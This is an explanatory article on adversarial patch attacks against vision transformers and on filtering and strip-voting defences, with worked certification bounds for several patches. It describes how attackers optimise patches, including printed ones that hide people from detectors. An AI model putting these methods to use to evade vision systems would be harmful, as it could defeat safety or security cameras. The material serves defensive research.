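# Filtering defences for vision transformers against multiple adversarial patches

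## What are adversarial patches and vision transformers?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make the classifier give the wrong label. The attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A person can usually see the patch and still name the object beside it, but the classifier often can't. A vision transformer is a widely used kind of classifier that cuts the image into squares, turns each square into a vector, and mixes information among all the vectors before it picks a label.

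Filtering defences try to suppress the attacker's pixels, or the vectors that the transformer computes from them, before they can change the label. Most defences against patches assume only one per image. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) put a filter in front of a vision transformer and tested it with up to four patches in the same image.

### What the attacker changes

Write the image as x, a long list of pixel values. The attacker chooses a mask q of the same shape, with ones inside the patch and zeros everywhere else, and a set of new pixel values δ. The attacked image is then

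x' = (1 − q)·x + q·δ

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where q is 0, the original pixel survives untouched. Where q is 1, the original pixel is gone and δ stands in its place. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used this form for patches that cover about 2% of an image and stay off its main object, and Khanal and colleagues took it over. Nothing in the formula ties q to a single square. Put ones in four separate squares and the same line describes four patches, whose summed area, as a share of the image, is the total patched area.

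Most earlier attacks added a faint perturbation δ to the whole image, x' = x + δ, and changed no pixel value by more than some small ε, so a person would see no difference. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped that limit and replaced part of the image outright. They argued that defences against small perturbations may not hold against large local ones, since an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has no reason to keep changes within ε.

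A patch attack leaves some pixels unaltered for a filter to use, whereas a faint perturbation leaves no pixel that the defender can trust. If the patches cover 4% of the image in total, the other 96% of the pixels are exactly as the camera recorded them, but the defender doesn't know which pixels those are.

Patches also work when printed and placed in a real scene. Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Faint noise is harder to use this way. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) attributes this to the noise losing its effect when the camera angle or lighting changes, but this is not always true. Brown and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which printed faint perturbations still worked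 after both changes.

An attacker has less control over a printed patch than over a digital one. In a digital attack, the attacker writes δ straight into the image file and controls every pixel exactly. Some of the patches Karmon and colleagues made for a single image depended on this control so heavily that a shift of one pixel restored the correct label. In part of their work, they also allowed values outside the range an image file can hold, which no printer could reproduce. A printed patch has to work at many positions, sizes and angles, so Brown and colleagues varied all three at random while optimising theirs.

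Vision transformers are vulnerable to patches designed for printing. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, simulated the creases of worn fabric on their patches and tested them on four transformers they had trained to distinguish images with people from images without. The patches hid the person in 40.04% of cases for the most resistant model and 99.97% for the weakest. But the patches were between 30% and 60% of the image size, so the result is weak evidence about how well patches of 1% would work.

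### What the attacker knows and wants

The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, separates attackers' knowledge from their goals. Keeping the two apart helps when interpreting any reported number.

A white-box attacker has access to the classifier, including its weights, and can compute how a small change to each patch pixel would change the classifier's scores. The attacker then uses these gradients to improve the patch step by step. A black-box attacker has no such access, and must either query the classifier or build the patch on other models and hope that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. Khanal and colleagues write in their introduction that patches need no access to the model, which is true of patches that transfer in this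 way, but the attack they ran, LaVAN, is white-box.

An attack may be called "white-box" even if the attacker knows only the classifier and not the filter in front of it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the whole defended system, which is a harder test for the defence to pass.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The same patches can have a much higher success rate under the second definition. Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3, another standard classifier, with patches made for single images. The classifier output the chosen label with at least 90% confidence in 79% of attempts, output it at any confidence in 91%, and output some wrong label in 98%.

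### From an image to a label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer in its standard form. The model cuts a colour image of 224×224 pixels into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels, 14 along each side. Much of the literature calls these squares "patches", but "tile" is safer here because it avoids confusion with adversarial patches.

A tile holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector, called the tile's token. In ViT-Base, the smallest model in the original paper, the token also has 768 entries. The model then adds a learned position vector to each token, because the token would not otherwise record where its tile lay in the image. It also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token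 does not come from a tile and starts from the same learned values for every image.

The tokens pass through a series of layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention moves information between tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token on its own. Each part adds its result to the token that came in, so the old content carries forward. After the last layer, the model uses only the class token to compute a score for every possible label, and it predicts the label with the highest score. ImageNet, the benchmark that most of this research uses, has 1,000 labels. Information about the 196 tiles can affect the prediction only if it reaches the class token.

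Self-attention is where the tokens meet. From each token the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. Stack them into matrices Q, K and V, one row for each token, and the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens, large when the query of the first resembles the key of the second. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate; *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for language, gives the suspicion that long keys would otherwise produce scores so large that training slows down. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to one. Call the weights Aᵢⱼ. Token i then receives

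Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

a weighted average of the values of all 197 tokens. ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel in every layer, each time with different learned matrices, and combines the results.

### Why one corrupted token matters

A corrupted token is one whose tile overlaps an adversarial patch. The sum above runs over every token, and the weight Aᵢⱼ is never zero because an exponential is never zero. A corrupted token j therefore contributes Aᵢⱼ vⱼ to every other token i, including the class token, in the first layer. From the second layer on, the tokens of clean tiles also pass on some of its influence.

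A corrupted token's influence on the other tokens depends on its attention weight. If all 197 scores in a row of the attention matrix are equal, each token gets a weight of 1/197, about 0.5%, and one corrupted token has little effect. But softmax exponentiates the scores, so a corrupted token that scores 5.3 above the others takes about half of the total weight. The attacker chooses the pixels, which determine the token's key and value. A white-box attacker can therefore search for pixels that produce a high score with many queries at once and a misleading value.

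Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found signs of this when they compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size, trained in the same way. The transformers' attention shifted towards adversarial patches, but tiles damaged by ordinary corruptions received less weight. The mechanism therefore copes well with accidental damage but badly with damage designed to exploit it, which is a reason for caution about any defence whose evidence comes from scanner artefacts or random noise.

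A convolutional network, the older design, combines only neighbouring pixels in each layer, so a patch's influence spreads outward gradually. The contrast with transformers is only partial. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reaches in a trained transformer, some of the parallel attention operations in the lowest layers already covered most of the image, while others stayed local.

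A transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image can also help the defender. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that a transformer can drop the tokens of a hidden region and process only the rest. They found that transformers classify an image from one narrow strip better than convolutional networks do. Strip voting builds on this by classifying many such strips separately and taking the majority label.

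### How many tiles a patch touches

A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a patch covering one per cent of it has about 502. The smallest square patch with at least that many pixels is 23×23, or 529 pixels. It cannot fit inside a single tile, which is 16 pixels wide.

If the left edge of the patch falls on one of the first ten pixel columns of a tile, the patch spans two columns of tiles. If it falls on one of the last six, the patch spans three. The same holds vertically, so of the 256 possible alignments with the grid, 100 make the patch touch four tiles, 120 make it touch six and 36 make it touch nine. Even a tile that the patch barely overlaps yields a corrupted token, because the first matrix mixes all 768 numbers in the tile, but a thin sliver of pixels gives the attacker less control over that token.

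Khanal and colleagues placed their patches in the corners of the image. A 23×23-pixel patch in a corner touches four tiles, so four such patches touch 16 of the 196 tiles, or 8.2%, while covering 4.2% of the image's area. A single 46×46-pixel patch in a corner has the same total area but touches only nine tiles.

The attacker can instead align the patch with the grid. Gu and colleagues used 16×16-pixel patches that each coincided with a tile. Such a patch covers about 0.5% of the image and corrupts one token, and the attacker controls every pixel value in that tile.

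### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under the specific attack tested. Certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no attack within a stated limit can change the label. The limit might be, for example, one square patch covering up to 2% of the pixels, with any content and at any position in the image.

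*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defines certification formally. Let A(x) be the set of all images that the attacker can make from x, let y be the true label and let D be the defended classifier. The image is certified if D(x') = D(x) = y for every x' in A(x). The proof must cover attackers who know the defence completely. Certification also requires the true label, so certified accuracy describes a labelled test set and does not guarantee a correct prediction for any individual photograph outside it.

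Users want to know the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted attack. Nobody can measure it directly because A(x) is too large to search. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, since a proof may fail for an image that is safe, while robust accuracy gives an upper bound because testers may have missed a successful patch. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) draws the same contrast for perturbations of limited size, where certified accuracy is a lower bound whatever the attacker does and empirical accuracy covers only a fixed set of attacks.

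Certified accuracy and robust accuracy, which is measured under a particular attack, therefore can't be ranked against each other directly. One model from Salman and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 69.3% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 43.8% against one patch of 1% of the pixels, so its worst-case accuracy lies between 43.8% and 69.3%. If a rival defence scores 53% under some attack, its worst-case accuracy lies between 0% and 53%, so it could be better or far worse. Salman and colleagues recall that stronger adaptive attacks broke several defences supported only by measured results. However, if one defence's certified accuracy exceeds another's robust accuracy on the same images and with the same limit on the attacker, the first has the better worst-case accuracy.

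A certified accuracy figure holds only for the patch sizes and numbers covered by the proof. PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence, reached 26% certified accuracy on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the pixels, but that version gave no guarantee against larger ones. A proof for one patch also doesn't automatically extend to four.

Papers do not always distinguish robust accuracy from certified accuracy. Khanal and colleagues report "robust accuracy", but their formula requires the correct label to win the vote over strips by a safety margin, and Salman and colleagues use such a margin to certify an image. For the Salman defence under one 1% patch, Khanal and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 43.8%, the same figure that Salman and colleagues had published as certified accuracy.

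## What changes when an attacker uses several patches?

A robust accuracy figure is more informative when the attacker has searched thoroughly for the patch pixels. A white-box attacker optimises them over hundreds or thousands of gradient steps. Attacks differ in the objective they try to maximise and in the range of images and positions for which a single patch must work.

### How attackers optimise a patch

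A printed patch has to work in scenes that the attacker has never seen. Let paste(p, x, l, t) be the image that results when the attacker rotates and rescales patch p by a transformation t and pastes it into image x at location l. Brown and colleagues searched for the patch p that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | paste(p, x, l, t)) ]

where ŷ is the target label and E is an average over random images, locations and transformations. The averaging keeps the patch from depending on one background, but it costs area. By Karmon and colleagues' account of the results, a patch needed about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, even with full access to the classifier.

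LaVAN, Karmon and colleagues' own attack, maximises a difference between two scores:

M_target(x') − M_source(x')

The attack works on the logits, the scores that the classifier computes before the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the logit of the target label while lowering that of the source label, which is the label the classifier gave the clean image. Logits can change independently, unlike probabilities, which must sum to one. Karmon and colleagues report that this speeds up the search. They also trained patches over 100 images and random locations, using only pixel values that an image file can hold. When placed in the corner of unseen images, these patches, which covered 2% of the image, produced the target label in 74.1% of cases.

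Brown and colleagues suggested that a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues disputed this. They computed which pixels would have to change to correct the label of a patched image, and found that the most active patch-sized region overlapped the real patch in at most 5.4% of cases. Gu and colleagues made a similar measurement on ResNet50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer of about the same size. A tile-sized patch, covering 0.51% of the image, accounted for 0.42% of the total gradient on ResNet50 and 1.98% on DeiT-small. The saliency explanation therefore fits transformers better than the convolutional networks for which Brown and colleagues proposed it. Even on DeiT-small, the largest gradient value lay inside the patch in only 8.3% of cases, so a defender who looked only for that peak would usually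 miss the patch.

### How one token draws attention

A change to a patch pixel affects other tokens through the corrupted token's value and through the attention weights. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) found that, in several trained transformers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, because the softmax output barely changes when one score dominates. An ordinary gradient attack therefore changes mainly the values and has little effect on the attention weights.

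Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, adds an objective that raises the pre-softmax attention score between every query and the key of the corrupted token. In trained models, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away, so a key that the attacker moves towards the query cluster becomes the best match for most queries at once. Training also makes keys easier to move. The largest factor by which the first layer's combined query and key matrix can stretch a vector was 0.80 before training, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. With one patch at a fixed location, covering 0.5% of the image, the attack reduced the robust accuracy of ViT models on ImageNet to as low as 0%.

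Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, also let the attacker choose the tile. For each tile, they added up the attention that all tokens pay to it in the fifth layer, then attacked the tile with the highest total. Their objective combined classification error with attention to the corrupted token, but the two goals conflicted. On DeiT-B, a one-tile attack that ignored attention reduced robust accuracy to 22.12%. Simply adding the attention term made the attack much weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 63.46%. When they removed the conflicting part of the gradients, robust accuracy fell to 18.95%. The attention term therefore lowered robust accuracy by only about three percentage points here, and most of the drop came from optimising classification error alone.

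The choice of tile mattered little too. Attacking a random tile left 24.76%, compared with 22.12% for the tile with the most attention. Gu and colleagues likewise found that DeiT-tiny was about equally vulnerable at every position, while patches on ResNet18 worked best near the centre. An attacker limited to the corners therefore loses little effectiveness against a transformer of this kind.

### Are transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks?

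Both groups measured the effect of attacking more tiles. Gu and colleagues trained the convolutional networks with the same recipe as the transformers and measured the fooling rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the attack. Fu and colleagues used the publicly released models and measured robust accuracy.

| Tiles attacked | DeiT-small fooled (Gu and colleagues) | ResNet50 fooled (Gu and colleagues) | DeiT-small still correct (Fu and colleagues) | ResNet50 still correct (Fu and colleagues) |
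|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% | 6.25% | 24.00% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% | 0.20% | 6.65% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% | 0.00% | 1.04% |

The transformer does worse in every row. Two tiles, about 1% of the image, are nearly enough to defeat it completely. A white-box attacker gains little from a third or fourth patch if the transformer is undefended. Extra patches are useful against a defended one, because the defence may remove some of them.

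Earlier studies had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but they tested small perturbations of the whole image. Fu and colleagues argue that the ranking depends on how many pixels in a tile the attacker changes and by how much. When they limited each pixel in one tile to a change of 8/255, DeiT-small kept 66.83% robust accuracy and ResNet50 kept 51.16%. Without the limit, the order reversed. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on smaller models and found that small changes to one tile fooled the transformer more often, with DeiT-tiny fooled in 11.2% of cases and ResNet18 in 2.9%. The two groups may disagree because of how the convolutional networks were trained. Both found transformers less robust to patches with unrestricted pixels, which are the ones that matter here.

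Gu and colleagues also tested whether attention is the cause. Mixer, a network that cuts the image into the same tiles but has no self-attention, had a fooling rate of 31.36%, close to ResNet50's. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

### Do patches have to line up with the tiles?

Gu and colleagues took finished patches that were aligned with a tile and moved them. The fooling rate on DeiT-small dropped to about 0.3% when the patches moved by a single pixel, but was about 8% when they moved by exactly one tile. They describe the patches as still highly effective after a one-tile shift, which overstates the result for DeiT-small, although the rate for DeiT-tiny was closer to 29%.

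A patch works badly at a position it was not optimised for, but an attacker can optimise it for an unaligned position. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random, unaligned positions, the patches still fooled DeiT-small in 47.9% of cases, compared with 61.5% for aligned ones. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, therefore overstated the obstacle by taking patches' poor performance at new positions to mean that attacks on transformers had so far depended on perfect alignment.

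Shao's G-Patch has to work at any position. Shao trains a small network to turn random noise into a patch, pasting each patch at a random place in an image and using the target transformer's output to improve the network. The patch is universal and targeted, so it needs far more area than one made for a single image. On ViT-B, a patch of 48×48 pixels (4.6% of the image) produced the target label in 6.7% of cases, one of 64×64 (8.2%) in 69.6%, and one of 80×80 (12.8%) in 97.1%. Shao also printed patches and photographed them beside real objects with a phone, but reports only examples of these tests, without a success rate.

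Swin did worst in Shao's tests. The smallest patch succeeded in 59.5% of cases on Swin-B, about nine times its rate on ViT-B. This contradicts the results of Gu and colleagues, possibly because the attacks differed. Gu and colleagues made a tile-sized patch for each image, while Shao made one large patch for all images, and a model that resists one attack may not resist the other.

### The choices in a k-patch attack

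In a k-patch attack, the attacker replaces the pixels in k separate regions of the same image, so the mask q has ones in k separate places. The number k alone does not determine how strong the attacker is. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) defines a patch attack by the set of patches it permits, which fixes their size, shape, location and range of pixel values as well as their number.

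If the size limit for each patch stays the same, a larger k cannot hurt the attacker, who can leave any extra region unchanged. Most experiments with several patches, including the tile counts in the table above, keep this limit fixed, so the total patched area grows with k. The damage from four patches therefore doesn't show whether the attacker gained from having four locations or from having four times as many pixels.

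The attacker can fix the patches' positions in advance, choose them at random, or include them in the search. The attacker also decides whether all patches carry the same pattern. Copies are convenient because the attacker can print one design several times, and a 23×23-pixel pattern has 1,587 colour values to optimise however often it appears. Four independent patches of that size have 6,348. In joint optimisation, the attacker computes the effect of all four on the same output, so each patch can compensate for what the others fail to do. Joint optimisation can also produce any set of identical patches, so testing a defence only against copies may miss the strongest attack with that number of patches.

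### One 4% patch or four 1% patches

Four patches of 23×23 pixels cover 4.2% of the image, the same area as one patch of 46×46. An attacker who may place them anywhere can join them into that larger patch, so in the worst case the four-patch attack is at least as strong as the single-patch attack. Tests that fix the patches in the corners, like those of Filtered-ViT, exclude this arrangement.

Spread out, the four patches reach more tokens. The large patch touches between 9 and 16 tiles, depending on its alignment, while four small ones that share no tile touch between 16 and 36. Suppose that m corrupted tokens all have attention scores g higher than the other 197 − m tokens. Their combined share of the attention is

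m·eᵍ / (m·eᵍ + 197 − m)

One corrupted token needs a lead of 5.3 to reach half of the attention, while nine need 3.0 each and sixteen need 2.4 each, so the attacker can get the same influence from less extreme tokens. Real tokens are not this uniform, and many of the extra ones contain only a small part of the patch. When placed in the corners, both layouts completely cover only four tiles.

Removing one of several patches also achieves less than removing a single large patch, which would end the attack. If a defence restores four of the sixteen tokens in this example to ordinary scores, the other twelve still receive 42% of the attention. A defence that looks for the most suspicious region in an image can therefore work well against one patch and fail against four, even if it finds a real patch every time. Masking defences have a related problem because they have to cover every patch at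 once. DorPatch, an attack designed against them, spreads its changes over several regions.

Splitting a patch into four smaller ones with the same total area makes the attack harder to handle for a defence that has to locate every piece, but easier for a local filter. Such a filter can replace each pixel with a typical value from a square window around it, provided clean pixels outnumber patch pixels in that window. At the centre of a 46×46 patch, the window must be at least 67 pixels wide, compared with 33 at the centre of a 23×23 patch. A wider window destroys more detail because it takes in more unrelated parts of the picture.

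There is little direct evidence comparing one patch with several of the same total area. For transformers, the closest test is by Fu and colleagues, who let the attacker change 0.5% of an image's pixels, about one tile's worth, and varied how many tiles those pixels could be spread across. DeiT-small's robust accuracy was 7.89% with one tile, 3.61% with four and 1.44% with sixteen, then rose to 3.57% with all 196. ResNet50's fell from 24.00% with one tile to 0.16% with all of them. Fu and colleagues conclude that the harm to transformers levels off, but the rise at the end must come from an imperfect search, because an attacker who may use every tile can still choose the best sixteen. The changed pixels were also scattered, and a median-type filter removes scattered pixels far more easily than solid squares.

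Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared solid patches on a convolutional network that finds people in photographs. They placed on each person either one patch covering 20% of the box around them or two identical patches covering 10% each. Among successful attacks, the accuracy of Jedi, a detector that looks for regions with unusually dense detail, fell from 68.9% with one patch to 62.3% with two. The accuracy of Themis, which looks for clusters of strong activation inside the network, rose from 87.9% to 92.6%. The two layouts succeeded on different sets of images, so small differences mean little, but the results don't support a general rule that two patches are harder to detect than one of the same total area.

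### Attacks built from several regions

Attacks with separate regions are older than vision transformers. RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations, 2017) made classifiers misread road signs. Karmon and colleagues describe its method as placing a specific pattern of solid-coloured rectangles on the sign, and Brown and colleagues mention stickers on a stop sign. The rectangles form one design, so this is a joint attack, not a set of copies. Karmon and colleagues point out that the rectangles also hide parts of the object, and that many signs are little more than coloured rectangles themselves. Part of the effect may come from hiding the object, which a patch in the background can't do.

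An attacker can also give patches different roles. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) attacked deformable transformers in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, which appeared at the WACV conference in 2025. For each query, these models compute a few pointers (four, for example) to places in the image, and the query attends only to those places. A patch with a conspicuous key has little effect if no pointer leads to it, and Alam and colleagues report that the earlier attention attacks fail on these models.

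Their collaborative attack uses a source patch and a target patch. They optimise the source patch to move the pointers closer to the target's location and to raise the attention that goes with those pointers, and the target patch to increase the model's error. By changing less than 1% of the input, their attacks reduced an object detector's average precision on the COCO dataset to 0%. This result doesn't carry over to the classifiers in the table, because they had full access to the model and the task was detection.

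If a filter removes the source patch, most pointers should return to their usual places and the target patch should lose much of its influence. A set of similar patches doesn't have this weakness. An attack on a standard vision transformer doesn't need separate source and target patches, since every query already attends to every token, and each patch can both draw attention and mislead the model.

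### Realistic patches

A patch on clothing has to work despite folds, distance and changing light, and it attracts less notice if it looks like an ordinary print. To meet both demands, Cools and colleagues in 2025 rotated, resized, creased and relit the patch at random while optimising it, and added terms to the objective that reward smoothness and resemblance to a natural picture. IAP, another attack from 2025, is designed to produce patches that people can hardly see.

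How the transformer was trained made a large difference in tests by Cools and colleagues. The most resistant model, a ViT-B first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, missed the person in 40.04% of cases. The version trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k missed the person in 66.40%. Cools and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount and variety of training data, though one pair of models is weak evidence for this. They also describe the results as evidence that patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they optimised patches separately for each transformer, so it was mainly the method that transferred.

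All of these tests were digital, with one patch in each image. The patches were large enough to hide much of the scene, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the pattern and how many from the area it covered. Separating the two would require a comparison with random noise of the same size, which Cools and colleagues leave to future work.

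## How does voting over image strips work against several patches?

Strip voting classifies many narrow strips of an image and takes the majority label, so a patch can affect only the votes of the strips it overlaps. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed the method in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* and proved how large the winning label's lead must be to guarantee that one patch cannot change the result. The proof extends to several patches, but the required lead grows with each patch and can exceed the number of strips.

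### How the vote works

For an image 224 pixels wide and strips of width b = 19, the classifier first receives columns 0 to 18, with the rest of the image blank, and outputs a label. It does the same for columns 1 to 19, then 2 to 20, and so on. A strip that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge, so there are 224 strips, one starting at each column. Each label counts as one vote, and n_c is the number of votes for label c. The final prediction is the label with the largest n_c.

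An earlier method kept a few randomly scattered pixels instead of a strip, but scattered pixels are more likely to hit a patch. Levine and Feizi give the example of a 3×3 patch in an 8×8 image, with four pixels shown to the classifier. The chance that at least one of the four lies inside the patch is 46% if they are scattered and 25% if they form a 2×2 block. There are also far too many ways to scatter pixels to try them all, so the earlier method had to sample, and its guarantee held only with high probability. The strip method can try all 224 strips and get an exact count, which is why it is usually called derandomized smoothing.

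In Levine and Feizi's version, a strip votes for every label whose score passes a threshold and abstains if none does. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which many strips are completely black, using the threshold raised the best certified accuracy from 22.20% to 53.22%. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 57.36% to 58.08%. Salman and colleagues dropped the threshold in their vision transformer version, Smoothed-ViT, and gave each strip one vote. The guarantee has the same form in both versions.

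### The lead needed against one patch

Suppose a patch m pixels wide starts at column i. A strip starting at column x covers columns x to x + b − 1, so it overlaps the patch if x lies between i − b + 1 and i + m − 1. The number of such strips is

Δ = m + b − 1

and, because strips wrap around, it is the same wherever the patch lies. All other strips contain no patch pixels, so their votes cannot change.

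The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls the Δ strips that the patch touches. In each of them, the attacker can take one vote from the winning label and give one to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two. The winner c is therefore safe if, for every other label c',

n_c > n_c' + 2Δ

A lead of exactly 2Δ could end in a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label that comes earlier in the list, so that lead is enough when the leading label comes before the other label.

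At b = 19, a 23-pixel patch (1% of the image) touches 41 strips, and the winner needs to lead by more than 82 of the 224 votes. That takes 154 votes if all the others go to a single rival, but 84 can be enough if the others are scattered over many labels.

Assuming full control is pessimistic, since some of the 41 strips share only one column with the patch. But a patch that covers 1% of the image can cover 10% of a strip, so a strip is an easier target than the whole image. Levine and Feizi also attacked their defence on CIFAR-10. Counting votes gives an attacker no useful gradient, so they optimised the patch against the average of the strips' softmax scores. The measured accuracy stayed above the certified accuracy, as the proof guarantees.

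The guarantee depends on the patch's width, not its height. A lead that protects against a 23×23 patch also protects against one that is 23 pixels wide and runs from top to bottom, covering 10% of the image. A patch 126 pixels wide and 4 pixels tall covers only 1%, but it touches 144 strips, and no lead is large enough to protect against it.

Small objects are also difficult to certify. Salman and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall when the useful evidence is in a small region, because many strips miss it. An object 40 pixels wide appears in only 58 strips at b = 19. Even if all 58 vote for the correct label, its lead can't exceed 82 unless strips containing only background also vote for it.

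### The lead needed against k patches

Levine and Feizi's theorem covers one patch, but the same counting works for more. Together, k patches of width m touch at most kΔ strips, so a lead of more than 2kΔ is always enough. The worst case arises when no strip touches two patches, which requires at least b − 1 clean columns between neighbouring patches. For patches of 23×23 pixels, the winner's lead must exceed the following numbers of votes:

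| Patches | b = 19 | b = 25 | b = 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 94 | 118 |
| 2 | 164 | 188 | 236 |
| 3 | 246 | 282 | 354 |

A label can lead by at most 224 votes, so strips of width 19 can't certify any image against three patches that may lie anywhere, and strips of width 37 can't certify any image against two.

A better analysis of the vote totals would not fix this. Three well-separated patches touch 123 of the 224 strips at b = 19, and two touch 118 at b = 37, which is more than half in both cases. An attacker who controlled all of those strips could make any wrong label win, even if every clean strip voted correctly. A stronger guarantee would require either showing that the attacker can't control some of the touched strips or removing the patches before the vote. Filtered-ViT tries to remove them by filtering the image first.

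Narrower strips reduce Δ, but a certificate is possible only if 2k(m + b − 1) is less than 224. For 23-pixel patches, this limits the strip width to 89 pixels against one patch, 33 against two, 15 against three and 5 against four. Against five patches, even a strip one pixel wide is too wide. A five-pixel strip contains about 2% of the image, and against four patches the correct label would need a lead of more than 216 votes, so almost every strip would have to be classified correctly. Two patches of this size are probably the practical limit.

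Published results for one patch allow a rough estimate of certified accuracy against two. For ViT-B at b = 19, Salman and colleagues report certified accuracy of 43.8% for 1% patches, 38.3% for 2% and 34.3% for 3%. Certifying against these sizes requires leads above 82, 100 and 114 votes. Two 1% patches require a lead above 164 votes, and extending the trend linearly gives a certified accuracy of about 20%. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that a second 1% patch would more than halve certified accuracy.

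### Why corner patches are easier to survive

In the worst-case bound, the attacker can spread the patches across the width of the image. Khanal and colleagues instead put four patches in the corners, so the two on each side share columns. With 23-pixel patches, the left pair occupies columns 0 to 22 and the right pair occupies columns 201 to 223. Because strips wrap around, column 223 is next to column 0, so the four patches touch the same strips as a single block 46 columns wide, which is 46 + 19 − 1 = 64 strips. None of the papers gives this count, but it follows from the formula for Δ.

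The same four patches can touch very different numbers of strips at b = 19, although the total patched area is always 4.2% of the image:

| Position of the four patches | Strips touched | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked in the same columns | 41 | 82 |
| One in each corner | 64 | 128 |
| Spread out sideways | 164 | 328 (impossible) |

At b = 37, the corner patches touch 82 strips and the required lead rises to 164, which is still achievable. The number of patches and their total area therefore don't determine whether strip voting can withstand them.

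For the certificate, four corner patches are equivalent to one 46×46-pixel patch. The same straight-line estimate gives Smoothed-ViT a certified accuracy of about 30% against them at b = 19. That figure would apply only if the attacker keeps to the corners, which a defender can rarely count on.

If the first two patches are in the top corners, adding two in the bottom corners doesn't affect any new strips. Instead, patches can cover up to about 20% of a strip that the attacker already reaches, rather than 10%. Any further loss of accuracy must come from greater control over the same 64 votes.

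Strip voting has trouble with several patches because together they can reach too many strips. Khanal and colleagues write that the guarantees of Smoothed-ViT do not extend well to several patches. This is true if the patches can be anywhere, but the corner layout that Khanal and colleagues use is one of the easier ones for a vote over columns. They also argue that smoothing assumes noise spread over the whole image. Other forms of smoothing do assume this, but strip voting was designed for local patches.

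### Why transformers suit strips

Voting over 224 strips requires 224 classifications per image. At b = 19, more than 90% of the pixels in each classifier input are blank. A vision transformer can drop the tokens of blank tiles, but a convolutional network must process the blank area.

Salman and colleagues drop the tokens for tiles that lie entirely outside the strip. They do this after adding the position vectors and before the first attention layer, and it hardly changes accuracy. If a strip covers only part of a tile, they keep the token and set the pixels outside the strip to zero.

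Keeping only the tiles that a strip overlaps greatly reduces computation. A strip 19 pixels wide overlaps two columns of tiles at 14 of its 16 possible alignments with the grid and three at the other two, so the model usually keeps 28 of 196 tile tokens. With 28 tokens, the computation needed to compare tokens in self-attention falls to about 1/49 of that for the full image, because it grows with the square of the number of tokens. The computation needed to process each token separately falls to 1/7.

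Salman and colleagues timed strip voting on 1,024 images. It took 149.5 seconds with ResNet-50 and 31.5 seconds with ViT-B, even though ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters. Without the defence, ViT-B took 0.95 seconds, so strip voting made it about 33 times slower.

Using only every tenth strip cut the time to 3.2 seconds. When strips start s columns apart, a patch touches at most ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. Salman and colleagues print this formula without b, but their results fit the version that includes it. At b = 19 and s = 10, patches of 23 and 32 pixels can each touch up to five strips, and certified accuracy is 36.9% for both.

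Rounding up hurts the smaller patch more. The required lead for a 1% patch rises from 37% to 43% of all votes, and certified accuracy falls from 43.8% to 36.9%. For a 2% patch, the required lead hardly changes, and certified accuracy drops by 1.4 points.

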